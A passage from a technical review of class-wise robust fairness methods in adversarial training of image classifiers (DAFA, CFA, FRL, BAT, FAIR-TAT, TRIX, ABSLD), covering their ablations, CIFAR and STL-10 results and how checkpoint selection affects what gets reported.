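The weight multiplies both the clean loss and the radius, while β stays the same for every class. Lee and colleagues chose a uniform β because of the β sweep by Wei and colleagues, and their own results agreed with it.

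However, the penalty relative to the clean loss still differs between classes. In the example, dividing β = 6 by each class's weight gives 4.4 for cats, 7.8 for dogs and 6.9 for trucks. CFA also makes the clean loss count for more in hard classes, so the two methods balance the loss of a hard class in a similar way but set its radius differently.

DAFA computes the weights only once, after a warm-up of ordinary TRADES training for the first 70 of 110 epochs. As in CFA, the predictions come from the attack that training already runs. The only extra computation is a pass over the pairs of classes.

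Because the weights are set only once, an early mistake about which class is harder persists. The direction of a transfer depends only on which class has the lower $p_i(i)$, however small the difference. Suppose $p_i(i)$ is 0.45 for cats and 0.46 for dogs, and the network gives a probability of 0.45 to "dog" for cats and to "cat" for dogs. This pair alone would set the radius to 9.7/255 for cats and 6.3/255 for dogs. If the two values of $p_i(i)$ were swapped, the radii would swap too.

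### One radius for several boundaries

The argument for DAFA concerns one boundary at a time, but each class has a single radius that affects its boundaries with all other classes. In the three-class example, the training radius for cats is 4.7/255 larger than for dogs and 3.9/255 larger than for trucks. Under the two-class model, the cat-truck boundary would move about 80% as far as the cat-dog boundary, although cats received more than three times as much weight from dogs as from trucks.

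The boundary between dogs and trucks would move the wrong way. Dogs are harder than trucks and receive some weight from them, but they give so much to cats that their radius ends up smaller than the trucks' radius. This should have little effect on dogs here, because the network rarely mistakes them for trucks. It could matter more for a class with two close neighbours, one harder and one easier.

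Lee and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, transfers between similar classes were much larger than those between dissimilar ones, and hard classes tended to have higher weights than the classes that resemble them. The formula is designed to produce this pattern. But boundaries between dissimilar classes may also have moved, because ten classes form 45 pairs and there are only ten radii to adjust.

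### Results on CIFAR-10

With an 18-layer network, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% for TRADES to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.1%. Lee and colleagues attacked the networks with A³ at 8/255 and averaged the results over the last five epochs of three training runs. The worst-class figures had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the 9.2-point gain is far too large to be due to chance. Average clean accuracy hardly changed, and worst-class clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.9%.

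Reduced robust overfitting probably doesn't explain most of this gain. Robust overfitting usually starts after the learning rate drops, and the first drop came at epoch 100, so it had only ten epochs to develop. The TRADES baseline also shows little sign of a decline. Its average robust accuracy is 49.8%, compared with the 48.3% that Wei and colleagues measured for TRADES at its best checkpoint, though they used a different schedule and attack. However, the gain comes from the clean-loss weights and the radii together, so it doesn't show that larger radii for hard classes raise peak robustness.

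The choice of λ matters a good deal. At λ = 0, every weight is 1 and DAFA is the same as TRADES:

| λ | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% / 65.7% | 49.8% / 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% / 69.1% | 49.5% / 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 81.6% / 67.9% | 49.1% / 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% / 64.5% | 48.4% / 32.0% |
| 2.0 | 79.8% / 62.2% | 47.4% / 29.3% |

Worst-class robust accuracy was highest at λ = 1.5, so the main result does not use the best setting for the worst class. At λ = 2, every measure was worse than at λ = 1.5. The transfers may have become so large that one of the donor classes was now the worst. In the three-class example, doubling λ to 2 would leave dogs with a training radius of 4.3/255 and cut the weight on their clean loss almost in half. The fall in worst-class clean accuracy also supports this explanation, because the original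 hard classes get more weight on their clean images as λ grows.

The length of the warm-up made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 epochs, and worst-class robust accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.6%. This eases the worry about locking in an early mistake, at least on CIFAR-10, where the predictions after 10 epochs evidently gave usable weights. With a 90-epoch warm-up, DAFA was active for only the last 20 epochs and still reached 30.5%, so a network that has trained normally for most of the schedule can apparently redistribute its robustness quite fast.

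The exact measure of similarity doesn't seem to matter much either. Replacing the predicted probabilities with the similarity between the classes' internal features gave a worst-class robust accuracy of 29.6%. Using the probability of mistaking the easier class for the harder one, instead of the reverse, gave 30.2%.

DAFA also helped at other regularization strengths, though less when β was small. The worst class gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy at β = 1, 6.3 points at β = 3 and 8.9 points at β = 9, and average robust accuracy never fell by more than 1 point.

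## Is the class the right unit for setting attack strength?

Fair Robust Learning, CFA and DAFA all give every cat image the same training radius. But the 18-layer network of Xu and colleagues misclassifies many cat images without any attack and classifies others correctly even under an attack of radius 8/255. No single radius suits both groups, so some methods set the attack strength for each image. Others keep one radius for the class or the whole dataset and change the direction of the attack or the label the network learns from.

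### A budget for every image

Per-image budgets are older than class budgets. Four methods are well known:

- Friendly adversarial training (FAT) runs PGD on each image but stops as soon as the network misclassifies it, or a few steps later. An image that flips easily therefore gets only a small change.
- Instance adaptive training stores a radius for each image and tests it as training proceeds. The radius grows if the network withstands a slightly larger attack, stays the same if it withstands only the current one, and shrinks otherwise.
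- Customized adversarial training, the method of *CAT*, starts each image at a radius of zero and raises it in small steps while the network still classifies the attacked image correctly. It also gives images with a larger radius a less certain label.
- Max-margin training (MMA) searches for the smallest change that flips each correctly classified image and trains on that change, up to a maximum distance. Images that the network already gets wrong enter training unaltered.

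All four rules use weaker attacks on images near a decision boundary. A hard class has more of these images, so its average training radius is smaller, as it is in CFA, even though none of the four rules sets the radius by class.

Wei and colleagues prefer the class as the unit because an average over a class is steadier than the result for a single image. CFA measures training accuracy on 4,900 images per CIFAR-10 class. If the true accuracy is 25%, sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, which changes the radius by only 0.05/255. For a single image, the attack either succeeds or fails, and the result may reverse an epoch later.

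Their results also count against FAT, whose worst class had a robust accuracy of 17.2%, about 3 points below that of ordinary PGD training. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern under 20 steps of PGD in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. FAT lowered the worst-class clean error from 31.4% to 27.8%, but raised the worst-class robust error from 81.2% to 83.2%. They also tested GAIRAT, which gives images that flip quickly a larger loss weight instead of a weaker attack. It had a higher worst-class clean error, 34.9%, but a lower worst-class robust error, 79.3%. The differences in robust error are small for classes with 1,000 test images each, but they suggest that how a method uses per-image information matters more than whether it has that information.

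### Stopping at the decision boundary

Sun and colleagues base Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) on two observations about a PGD-trained network. The network misclassifies images from some classes after fewer attack steps, and it assigns attacked images to some wrong classes much more often than to others. The number of steps correlates with a class's robust accuracy, but this is nearly true by definition, since a class whose images are misclassified early will have many misclassified images by the end of the attack.

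To even out the number of steps, BAT attacks each image with up to 10 steps of PGD within 8/255 and stops when the network misclassifies it. It keeps two versions of the image, $x^{\text{last}}$, the last one that the network classified correctly, and $x^{\text{first}}$, the first one it got wrong. If the image resists every step, the last two versions take their place. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{last}}),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i^{\text{first}})\big)\Big]+\alpha\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i^{\text{last}})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i^{\text{first}})\big)\Big]$$

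The first sum is TRADES with the two boundary versions in place of the clean image and the full-strength attack. In the second sum, $U$ is the uniform distribution over classes, and α sets the sum's weight.

Sun and colleagues describe BAT as adjusting the attack for each class, but their algorithm uses no class average. It stops the attack separately for each image, as FAT does. If the network initially misclassifies an image, both versions are the original image, and the KL penalty in the first sum is zero. Such images, which are most common in hard classes, therefore do nothing to make the network more stable under attack.

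The second sum is supposed to even out the wrong classes that attacks lead to. It does so only indirectly, because PGD still chooses the direction of each attack. The sum makes the network's predictions less certain, and for $x^{\text{last}}$ this amounts to label smoothing, in which the training label gives some probability to every class. Up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)=(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(p,\;\frac{y+\alpha U}{1+\alpha}\Big)$$

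where $p$ is the prediction and $y$ puts all the probability on the correct class. With α = 0.25 and ten classes, the network would learn to give 82% to the correct class and 2% to each of the others.

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and 20 steps of PGD, BAT had the lowest errors of the four methods here (FRL with limits of 7 points):

| | Clean error, average / worst class | Robust error, average / worst class |
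|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 13.4% / 31.4% | 52.9% / 81.2% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.8% / 36.3% | 47.4% / 73.8% |
| FRL | 15.1% / 27.5% | 51.3% / 76.2% |
| BAT | 12.9% / 25.9% | 44.5% / 70.3% |

BAT also had the lowest worst-class robust error on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 80.1% compared with 81.9% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, its worst-class robust error was 94%, compared with 97% for TRADES, a difference of three test images.

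Neither half of the objective reduced the worst-class robust error by itself. With the boundary versions but no uniform term, the error was 73.9%, about the same as with TRADES, although the worst-class clean error fell to 28.8%. With the uniform term but ordinary TRADES attacks, the robust error rose to 77.7%. Combining the two lowered it to 70.3%, 3.5 points below TRADES. However, there is no measure of variation across repeated runs to compare this difference with, and Zhao and colleagues found no worst-class advantage over TRADES when they reran BAT on the same architecture.

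### Attacks towards a chosen class

Sun and colleagues also removed four easy CIFAR-10 classes (cars, frogs, ships and trucks) and retrained the model. The worst-class robust error fell only from 81.2% to 80.5%. Like the five-class experiments behind DAFA, this suggests that hard classes are hard mainly because the model mistakes them for each other, so it may matter which wrong class an attack leads to.

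An ordinary attack is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss and takes the image to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. A targeted attack picks a wrong class in advance and changes the image to make the network predict it. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, train on targeted attacks and choose the targets from the network's mistakes. Their false positive score for class $j$ is

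$$C_{\text{FPS}}(j)=\frac{\text{images wrongly classified as }j}{\text{all misclassified images}}$$

If the network gives the label "cat" in a quarter of its mistakes, cats have a score of 0.25. FAIR-TAT draws targets in proportion to these scores, leaving out the image's own class. In the networks Medi and colleagues examined, cats had a high score, as expected, but so did planes, which have fairly high robust accuracy. A network can therefore often mistake other images for a class whose own images aren't hard to classify, and a rule based on class accuracy would not account for this.

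Medi and colleagues argue for targeted attacks using an example with three classes, two similar and one distinct. Untargeted attacks push images of the similar classes across the boundary between them and almost never towards the distinct class. They say this moves the distinct class's boundary outwards, which helps that class and hurts the other two. Targeted attacks also push some images of the similar classes towards the distinct one, so the network has to learn to resist attacks in that direction too.

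At the same radius, a targeted attack can't be stronger than the best untargeted one, because any change that turns a dog into a cat also counts as an untargeted success. FAIR-TAT compensates by using CFA's radius rule, under which a weaker attack raises training accuracy and higher accuracy raises every radius. FAIR-TAT's radii were larger than CFA's throughout training.

In the supplement, Medi, Jung and Keuper compare this rule with a constant radius of 8/255. The table shows average and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD:

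| Choice of targets | Weight averaging | Constant radius | Class-wise radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 43.6% / 19.0% | 46.2% / 18.4% |
| Uniform | Ordinary | 44.5% / 20.1% | 47.4% / 21.2% |
| Uniform | CFA's | 45.9% / 23.0% | 47.8% / 23.3% |
| By false positives | None | 43.5% / 17.7% | 46.6% / 19.7% |
| By false positives | Ordinary | 44.6% / 19.0% | 47.7% / 22.1% |
| By false positives | CFA's | 44.8% / 22.3% | 48.3% / 24.6% |

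Class-wise radii raised average robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points in every row. The effect on the worst class varied more, from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.1, and the standard deviations over repeated runs reached 2.7 points. Choosing targets by false positives beat choosing them uniformly only with class-wise radii. With a constant radius, uniform targets did better for the worst class in all three rows.

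The comparison doesn't hold the average radius fixed. Under a weak targeted attack, the network probably classifies more than half of the attacked training images correctly, in which case the CFA rule sets the average radius above 8/255. With false-positive targets and no weight averaging, class-wise radii also lowered average clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.5%, as expected from a stronger attack overall. A run with one larger radius for all classes would show how much of the gain depends on the differences between classes.

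On their own, targeted attacks mostly improved clean accuracy. With a constant radius and no weight averaging, worst-class clean accuracy was 66.4% for ordinary adversarial training and above 73% for both versions of FAIR-TAT. The two versions' average robust accuracy was about 2 points below the 45.6% of ordinary adversarial training. Their worst-class robust accuracy was 0.8 and 2.1 points above its 16.9%, but these gains are within the variation between runs.

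The full method looked better under AutoAttack than under PGD. Over five runs, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 15.4% to 18.7%, or from 19.3% to 24.8% with CFA's weight averaging, and average robust accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Under PGD, the worst-class gain without weight averaging was only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, adding FAIR-TAT to TRADES raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the worst tenth of classes from 1.7% to 4.8%. All these figures are from the last checkpoint, so some of the gains may come from reduced robust overfitting.

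### Weak attacks for easy classes

*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) uses both targeted and untargeted attacks, and chooses between them for each class using DAFA's class weights. Classes with above-average weights, usually the hard ones, get untargeted attacks, and the others get targeted attacks towards a randomly chosen wrong class. From epoch 71 of 110, the weights also multiply the radius and the clean loss, as in DAFA. Hard classes therefore tend to train with larger radii, whereas FAIR-TAT, by the same three researchers, gave them smaller ones.

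With these weights, a fairly hard class can receive weak attacks. In the three-class example used for DAFA, cats would face untargeted attacks, but dogs, the second-hardest class, would face targeted attacks at the smallest radius of the three.

The two papers' results also conflict on how targeted attacks affect hard classes. In TRIX's tests, a version of TRADES with only targeted attacks did worse than ordinary TRADES on weak classes such as cats and dogs, both on clean images and under attack, and slightly better on some strong classes. In FAIR-TAT's tests, targeted attacks raised the worst class's clean accuracy. Most of the FAIR-TAT runs trained only on attacked images, while TRADES also trains on clean ones, but neither paper tests whether this difference in the loss explains the conflict.

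A theorem in *TRIX* is meant to justify untargeted attacks for weak classes. It places the classes at equal distances along a line and requires a linear score to rank one class above all the others. No linear score can do this for a class with neighbours on both sides, because the score always rises in one direction. The theorem therefore fails for exactly the classes with the most neighbours. The case for the method depends on experiments instead.

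Medi and colleagues switched the parts of the method on separately, which shows how much the kind of attack adds. These are worst-class robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255:

| | Untargeted attacks only | Attack type by class |
|---|---|---|
| Same radius and loss weight for all | 26.8% (TRADES) | 28.2% |
| Class-wise radii | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| Class-wise radii and loss weights | 36.5% (DAFA) | 38.9% (TRIX) |

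Choosing the attack type by class added 1.4 points to TRADES and 2.4 points to DAFA, but lowered the score by 0.5 points when combined with class-wise radii alone. Class-wise radii added 4.4 points with untargeted attacks and 2.5 with mixed ones. The loss weights added more than either. The table gives no standard deviations, so the half-point drop may be noise.

In the main results, which use A³, TRIX reached a worst-class robust accuracy of 32.7% on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, compared with 30.2% for DAFA and 23.1% for TRADES. All three averaged between 49% and 50%. TRIX's lead over DAFA was 0.7 points with a variant of that network, 1.4 points with WRN28 and 0.4 points on STL-10, about one standard deviation or less in each case. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured the results. The main text describes averages over the last five epochs, while the appendix also mentions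 reporting the highest worst-class accuracy among the final checkpoints.

### Changing the label and leaving the radius alone

The uniform term in BAT smooths the labels of every class equally. Zhao and colleagues tested smoothing that differs by class. They trained one 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and labels that gave 80% to the correct class, and another with 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Robust accuracy in the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average stayed at about 52%. The training radius was the same for all classes, so a class's robustness can improve considerably without a change in its perturbation budget.

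A sharper label requires a more confident prediction, so training keeps improving the network's predictions on hard classes when they could already match the labels of easy ones. In this respect, a sharp label acts like a larger loss weight. *CAT* follows the same pattern for individual images, giving easy ones a larger radius and, with it, a smoother label.

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD) turns this into an automatic rule. It trains a small network, the student, to match the predictions of a larger robust network, the teacher. A temperature τ controls how sharp the teacher's predictions are. If the teacher gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the same prediction becomes about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. After each epoch, the temperature for class $k$ changes according to

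$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

Here $R_k$ is the student's average cross-entropy loss on attacked images of class $k$, $\bar R$ is the mean over all classes, and $\eta_\tau$ starts at 0.1. A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature and therefore sharper labels. Clean images have separate temperatures that follow the same rule.

Because of the division, the temperature of the class furthest from the average changes by the full $\eta_\tau$, however small the gap. Temperatures start at 1 and stay between 0.5 and 5. If cats were always the furthest from the average and $\eta_\tau$ stayed at 0.1, their temperature would reach the lower limit after five epochs. Like the CFA radius rule, this rule doesn't test whether a different setting would serve the class better.

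ABSLD's closest baseline is RSLAD, the distillation method it extends, which uses the same temperature for every class. Under AutoAttack, ABSLD raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25.5% to 31.0% with an 18-layer student and from 23.9% to 30.3% with MobileNet-v2, a smaller network. Average robust accuracy fell by 1.0 and 2.0 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6% with the 18-layer student.

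A method can also vary both labels and radii by class. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of ABSLD in which a hard class's radius can grow to 16/255 and an easy class's radius cannot fall below 98% of the usual one. They report that adding class-wise loss weights and radii improves ABSLD further.

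## How much do class budgets help, and which classes pay?

Class-specific labels can make hard classes more robust while every class keeps the same radius, so a better worst-class score isn't proof that class budgets work. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), CFA and DAFA all change the radii together with loss weights, regularization strengths or weight averaging. Researchers can separate these parts with ablations, in which they switch on one part of a method at a time and leave everything else as in the baseline.

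### The radii on their own

Wei and colleagues ran such tests for CFA, and Lee and colleagues ran them for DAFA. The table shows worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255, with changes computed before rounding:

| Method and training loss | Radius of hard classes | One radius for all | Class radii only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, PGD training | Smaller | 20.1% | 22.8% | +2.7 |
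| CFA, FAT | Smaller | 17.2% | 18.9% | +1.7 |
| CFA, TRADES | Smaller | 21.7% | 22.5% | +0.8 |
| DAFA, TRADES, 18-layer network | Larger | 21.3% | 23.6% | +2.3 |
| DAFA, TRADES, WRN28 | Larger | 26.2% | 28.8% | +2.6 |
| DAFA, PGD training | Larger | 18.3% | 15.2% | −3.0 |

The CFA rows use AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and the DAFA rows use A³ over the final epochs, so only the changes within a row are reliable. Five of the six changes are gains of less than 3 points, and CFA and DAFA move the radii of hard classes in opposite directions.

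In DAFA, the weights on the clean loss matter more than the radii. The weights alone raised accuracy on the worst class of the 18-layer network from 21.3% to 28.1%, and adding the radii raised it to 30.5%, so the radii account for about a quarter of the gain. On WRN28, the weights alone added 4.1 points and the full method added 8.0, more than the separate gains from the weights and radii combined. In the TRIX experiments, which used a PGD attack, DAFA's radii contributed more, at 4.4 of 9.7 points.

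CFA owes much of its gain to weight averaging. Both groups measured its parts with TRADES, and Lee and colleagues did so over the five epochs after the second drop in the learning rate:

| Average / worst-class robust accuracy | Wei and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.3% / 21.7% | 48.9% / 20.4% |
| With ordinary weight averaging | 49.7% / 24.2% | 50.6% / 22.2% |
| With class radii and regularization | 49.2% / 23.8% | 49.8% / 22.6% |
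| With class radii, regularization and ordinary averaging | not reported | 51.0% / 23.2% |
| Full CFA | 50.1% / 26.5% | 50.8% / 27.6% |

The two groups measured similar gains from the radii and regularization strengths, which together raised worst-class accuracy by 2.1 and 2.2 points. The gain was only 1.0 point when the network already used ordinary weight averaging. Switching from ordinary averaging to CFA's version, which leaves out networks with very low worst-class accuracy, then added another 4.5 points.

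CFA's averaging step seems to work partly as early stopping. Wei and colleagues found that, at the best checkpoint, it beat ordinary averaging by only 0.9 points with TRADES, 1.8 with PGD training and 1.6 with FAT. The 4.5-point gain came later in training, when robust overfitting had probably weakened the newest networks.

### Radii and weights in Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues also tested the two halves of FRL separately: Reweight, which changes only the penalties, and Remargin, which enlarges the radii. These are the results for an 18-layer network under PGD, with limits of 5 and 7 percentage points:

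| Average / worst-class robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, 5 points | CIFAR-10, 7 points | SVHN, 5 points | SVHN, 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight | 42.4% / 26.7% | 46.0% / 24.8% | 53.9% / 30.3% | 55.0% / 32.2% |
| Remargin | 48.1% / 24.5% | 46.5% / 24.9% | 51.1% / 33.0% | 54.5% / 35.2% |
| Both | 47.3% / 30.5% | 46.2% / 29.8% | 56.1% / 36.0% | 55.0% / 35.1% |

Ordinary PGD training had a worst-class robust accuracy of 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on SVHN. The difference between these figures and Remargin's cannot all be attributed to the radii, because FRL continues training a finished network and there is no run with the extra training alone. Remargin also seems to keep the penalties on clean error, since it lowered the worst-class clean error on CIFAR-10 from 33.8% to 24.9%. In DAFA's tests with TRADES, radii alone changed worst-class clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

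The step from Reweight to the full method better isolates the effect of the radii. It raised worst-class robust accuracy by 3.8 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.7 and 2.9 points on SVHN. The gains of 5.0 and 5.7 points are larger than any from class radii in the original ablations of CFA and DAFA, but the results have no standard deviations. With 5-point limits on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points, more than the 3.8 points for the worst class, so part of that gain may come from a stronger attack on many classes at once. With 7-point limits, the average hardly changed, and mainly the weaker classes improved. In Hardy's small reproduction, however, larger radii did not help the worst classes at all.

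### Why can opposite rules both help?

CFA and DAFA conflict less when their results are separated by training loss. With PGD training, both results favor smaller radii for hard classes, which raised worst-class accuracy by 2.7 points, while larger radii lowered it by 3.0. With TRADES, larger radii clearly helped, while smaller ones gave a gain of 0.8 points, not much more than the 0.5-point standard deviation between baseline runs.

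Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result with PGD training to its loss, which, unlike that of TRADES, doesn't include clean images. They argue that with two classes, the network can still correctly classify the region around a class's clean images, but with ten, it can assign that region to a third class. Consistent with this, the worst class's clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.9% when its radius grew. When they repeated the two-class test on birds and cats with PGD training, the class with the larger radius did better, as it had with TRADES.

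They also tried a fix, Adversarial Vertex Mixup, which picks a random point on the line between the clean and attacked versions of each image and trains on that point with the correct label. With this fix, larger radii for hard classes raised accuracy on the worst class by about 2 points, to 16.4%. This supports the explanation, although the network was weak, with an average robust accuracy of 41.8%.

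The two-class model with unequal spreads suggests another cause. In that model, a larger radius hurts a class once the classifier gets most of the class's attacked training points wrong. CFA's radii in the PGD run suggest that the classifier was already getting most of these points wrong for birds, cats, deer and dogs, so a still stronger attack could push the boundary further into those classes. The clean loss in TRADES counteracts this, because pushing the boundary far into a class also misclassifies its clean images, which the loss penalizes. Training accuracy by class would help separate the two explanations, but the ablation does not include it.

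CFA's radii may have had little effect with TRADES simply because they barely changed. Wei and colleagues describe a run with λ₂ = 0.4 in which hard classes trained at a regularization strength of about 6, the usual value. CFA's formula gives that strength when training robust accuracy is about 60%. At that accuracy, the radius rule with λ₁ = 0.3 would set these classes' radii at about 7.2/255, which is only 0.8/255 below the standard 8/255 and unlikely to have much effect either way.

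The methods also differ in overall attack strength. DAFA keeps the average radius at 8/255, while CFA lets it change during training. With PGD training, CFA's radii raised average robust accuracy by 0.9 points and also improved worst-class robust accuracy. A control with one shared radius, set to CFA's average in each epoch, would show whether the differences between classes mattered. None of these papers includes this control, and none tests both rules' radii on their own under the same loss and schedule.

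### Five methods rerun by one group

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with FRL, CFA, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) and WAT. The last is a method by Li and Liu that adjusts the loss weight of each class according to its errors on a validation set. They ran the code of each method with its own training schedule, then again with the schedule they use for DAFA, and attacked every network with A³. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

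| | Average clean accuracy | Average / worst-class robust accuracy | ρ | Average / worst-class robust accuracy, shared schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 49.8% / 21.3% | 0 | 49.8% / 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 44.7% / 25.8% | 0.11 | 47.6% / 26.5% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 50.8% / 27.6% | 0.32 | 48.3% / 27.0% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 45.9% / 17.8% | −0.24 | 45.9% / 17.6% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 46.3% / 28.6% | 0.27 | 47.0% / 28.8% |
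| DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% / 30.5% | 0.42 | 49.1% / 30.5% |

DAFA had the highest worst-class robust accuracy on both schedules. WAT, which uses the same radius for every class, came second, ahead of FRL and CFA, which vary it. DAFA's loss weights without its class-specific radii reached almost the same accuracy. A worst-class robust accuracy of about 28% on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require class budgets, though WAT sacrificed some average accuracy to reach it.

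The shared schedule changed worst-class accuracy by less than 1 point for every method, but it lowered CFA's average robust accuracy by 2.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours DAFA, because the other methods kept the CIFAR-10 settings from their original code. However, DAFA also did well on the schedules of CFA, FRL and BAT, where its worst-class accuracy stayed between 29.1% and 29.7%.

Unlike plain DAFA, CFA includes weight averaging. On CFA's schedule, DAFA with ordinary weight averaging reached 50.6% on average and 30.0% on the worst class, compared with 50.8% and 27.6% for CFA. DAFA gained little from averaging, even from CFA's version, which brought its worst class to 30.5%. CFA's version leaves out networks whose worst class is below 20%, but DAFA's worst class was near 30%, so its networks would rarely be left out.

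Other groups have confirmed the main results on CIFAR-10. In the rerun by Medi and colleagues for TRIX in 2025, DAFA beat TRADES by 7.1 points on the worst class, compared with 9.2 in the original paper. Wei and colleagues measured 25.4% for FRL under AutoAttack, close to the 25.8% in the table.

### A score that combines both accuracies

The column headed ρ combines the change in worst-class accuracy with the change in average accuracy. Lee and colleagues took the score from Li and Liu's work on WAT. If $W$ and $A$ are the worst-class and average accuracy of the baseline, and $W'$ and $A'$ are those of the new method, the values in the table follow from

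$$\rho=\frac{W'-W}{W}+\frac{A'-A}{A}$$

The formula printed in the DAFA paper has a minus sign between the two fractions, which is almost certainly a misprint for a plus sign. Relative to the baseline, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy by 43.3% and lowered average accuracy by 1.5%. Adding these two changes gives 0.42, as reported, while the printed formula would give 0.45. The printed formula would also give a method a higher score for losing average accuracy, and would rank FRL above CFA.

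The score ρ favours the worst class because it uses relative changes in worst-class and average accuracy, and the worst class starts from a lower accuracy. With the CIFAR-10 baseline, one point of worst-class accuracy counts as much as 2.3 points of average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where the worst class of TRADES has a robust accuracy of 1.3%, one point counts as much as 19. A gain of one test image in that class is enough to give DAFA a ρ of 0.73, its best score on any of the three datasets.

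ρ also depends on the choice of baseline. On STL-10, the same CFA networks have a ρ of 0.01 against TRADES trained on DAFA's schedule and 0.52 against TRADES trained on CFA's schedule. Worst-class accuracy is 7.7% for the first baseline and 5.5% for the second.

### Smaller gains on harder datasets

On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, most of the methods did not improve the worst class by a meaningful amount:

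| Average / worst-class robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, own schedule | CIFAR-100, shared schedule | STL-10, own schedule | STL-10, shared schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 25.6% / 1.3% | 25.6% / 1.3% | 31.4% / 7.7% | 31.4% / 7.7% |
| FRL | 24.9% / 1.8% | 24.4% / 1.3% | 29.0% / 7.9% | 28.3% / 8.5% |
| CFA | 23.5% / 1.7% | 24.7% / 1.1% | 31.9% / 7.7% | 31.4% / 7.9% |
| BAT | 23.4% / 0.2% | 22.8% / 0.1% | 23.4% / 3.2% | 24.0% / 3.6% |
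| WAT | 22.7% / 1.9% | 23.7% / 1.9% | 27.0% / 6.7% | 28.5% / 7.9% |
| DAFA | 25.1% / 2.3% | 25.1% / 2.3% | 30.0% / 10.7% | 30.0% / 10.7% |

DAFA's 3-point gain on STL-10 is the clearest exception. The gain amounts to 24 of the 800 test images in a class, and DAFA lowered average robust accuracy by 1.4 points, about twice the drop on CIFAR-10.

The low average of CFA on CIFAR-100 comes mainly from its weight averaging. The network reached 26.5% with CFA's class radii and regularization strengths but ordinary averaging, close to the 26.8% of TRADES with the same averaging. CFA's own averaging lowered this to 23.5%. Weaker training attacks, which the radius formula suggests as a cause, therefore explain little of the loss. The filter in CFA's averaging needs a reliable estimate of the worst class, and a 2% validation split leaves only 10 images per CIFAR-100 class.

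Worst-class results on CIFAR-100 are hard to interpret because each class has only 100 test images. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 50 test images each, by averaging robust accuracy over the worst fifth of classes. At a test radius of 4/255, CFA raised this average from 4.1% to 5.5% with TRADES and from 4.2% to 5.2% with PGD training, compared with ordinary weight averaging. Average robust accuracy across all classes rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. The worst fifth covers 2,000 test images, so these small gains are stronger evidence than a change of one or two images on CIFAR-100.

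### How the choice of checkpoint changes the result

In one ordinary PGD run by Wei and colleagues, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 23.5% at epoch 108 to 28.1% at epoch 110, while overall robust accuracy fell from 53.2% to 52.6%. Choosing between these two networks by overall accuracy alone, rather than also considering the worst class, would lower the reported worst-class accuracy by 4.6 points, which is more than most of the gains from class radii.

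Picking the best epoch also inflates the result. If worst-class accuracy varied randomly around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 20 independent epochs would average about 3.7 points above that level. Repeating the run five times does not remove this bias, since every run contributes its highest-scoring epoch. Wei and colleagues' rule for choosing the best checkpoints has the same bias, which is stronger for methods whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates more. The 0.8-point gain from CFA's radii with TRADES is small enough to come from a difference in this bias between methods.

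Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging results over five epochs in each of three runs. For FRL, they instead reported the result with the highest worst-class robust accuracy. This should make FRL look better than it is, so it strengthens the case for DAFA.

Their standard deviations should be treated with some caution. For CFA on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of worst-class accuracy is 0.04 points, less than the 0.1 points by which a single test image changes a class's accuracy. Three separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so closely. The small deviation probably reflects a weight average that had almost stopped changing, and is a poor guide to what another training run would give.

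### Which classes gain and which lose

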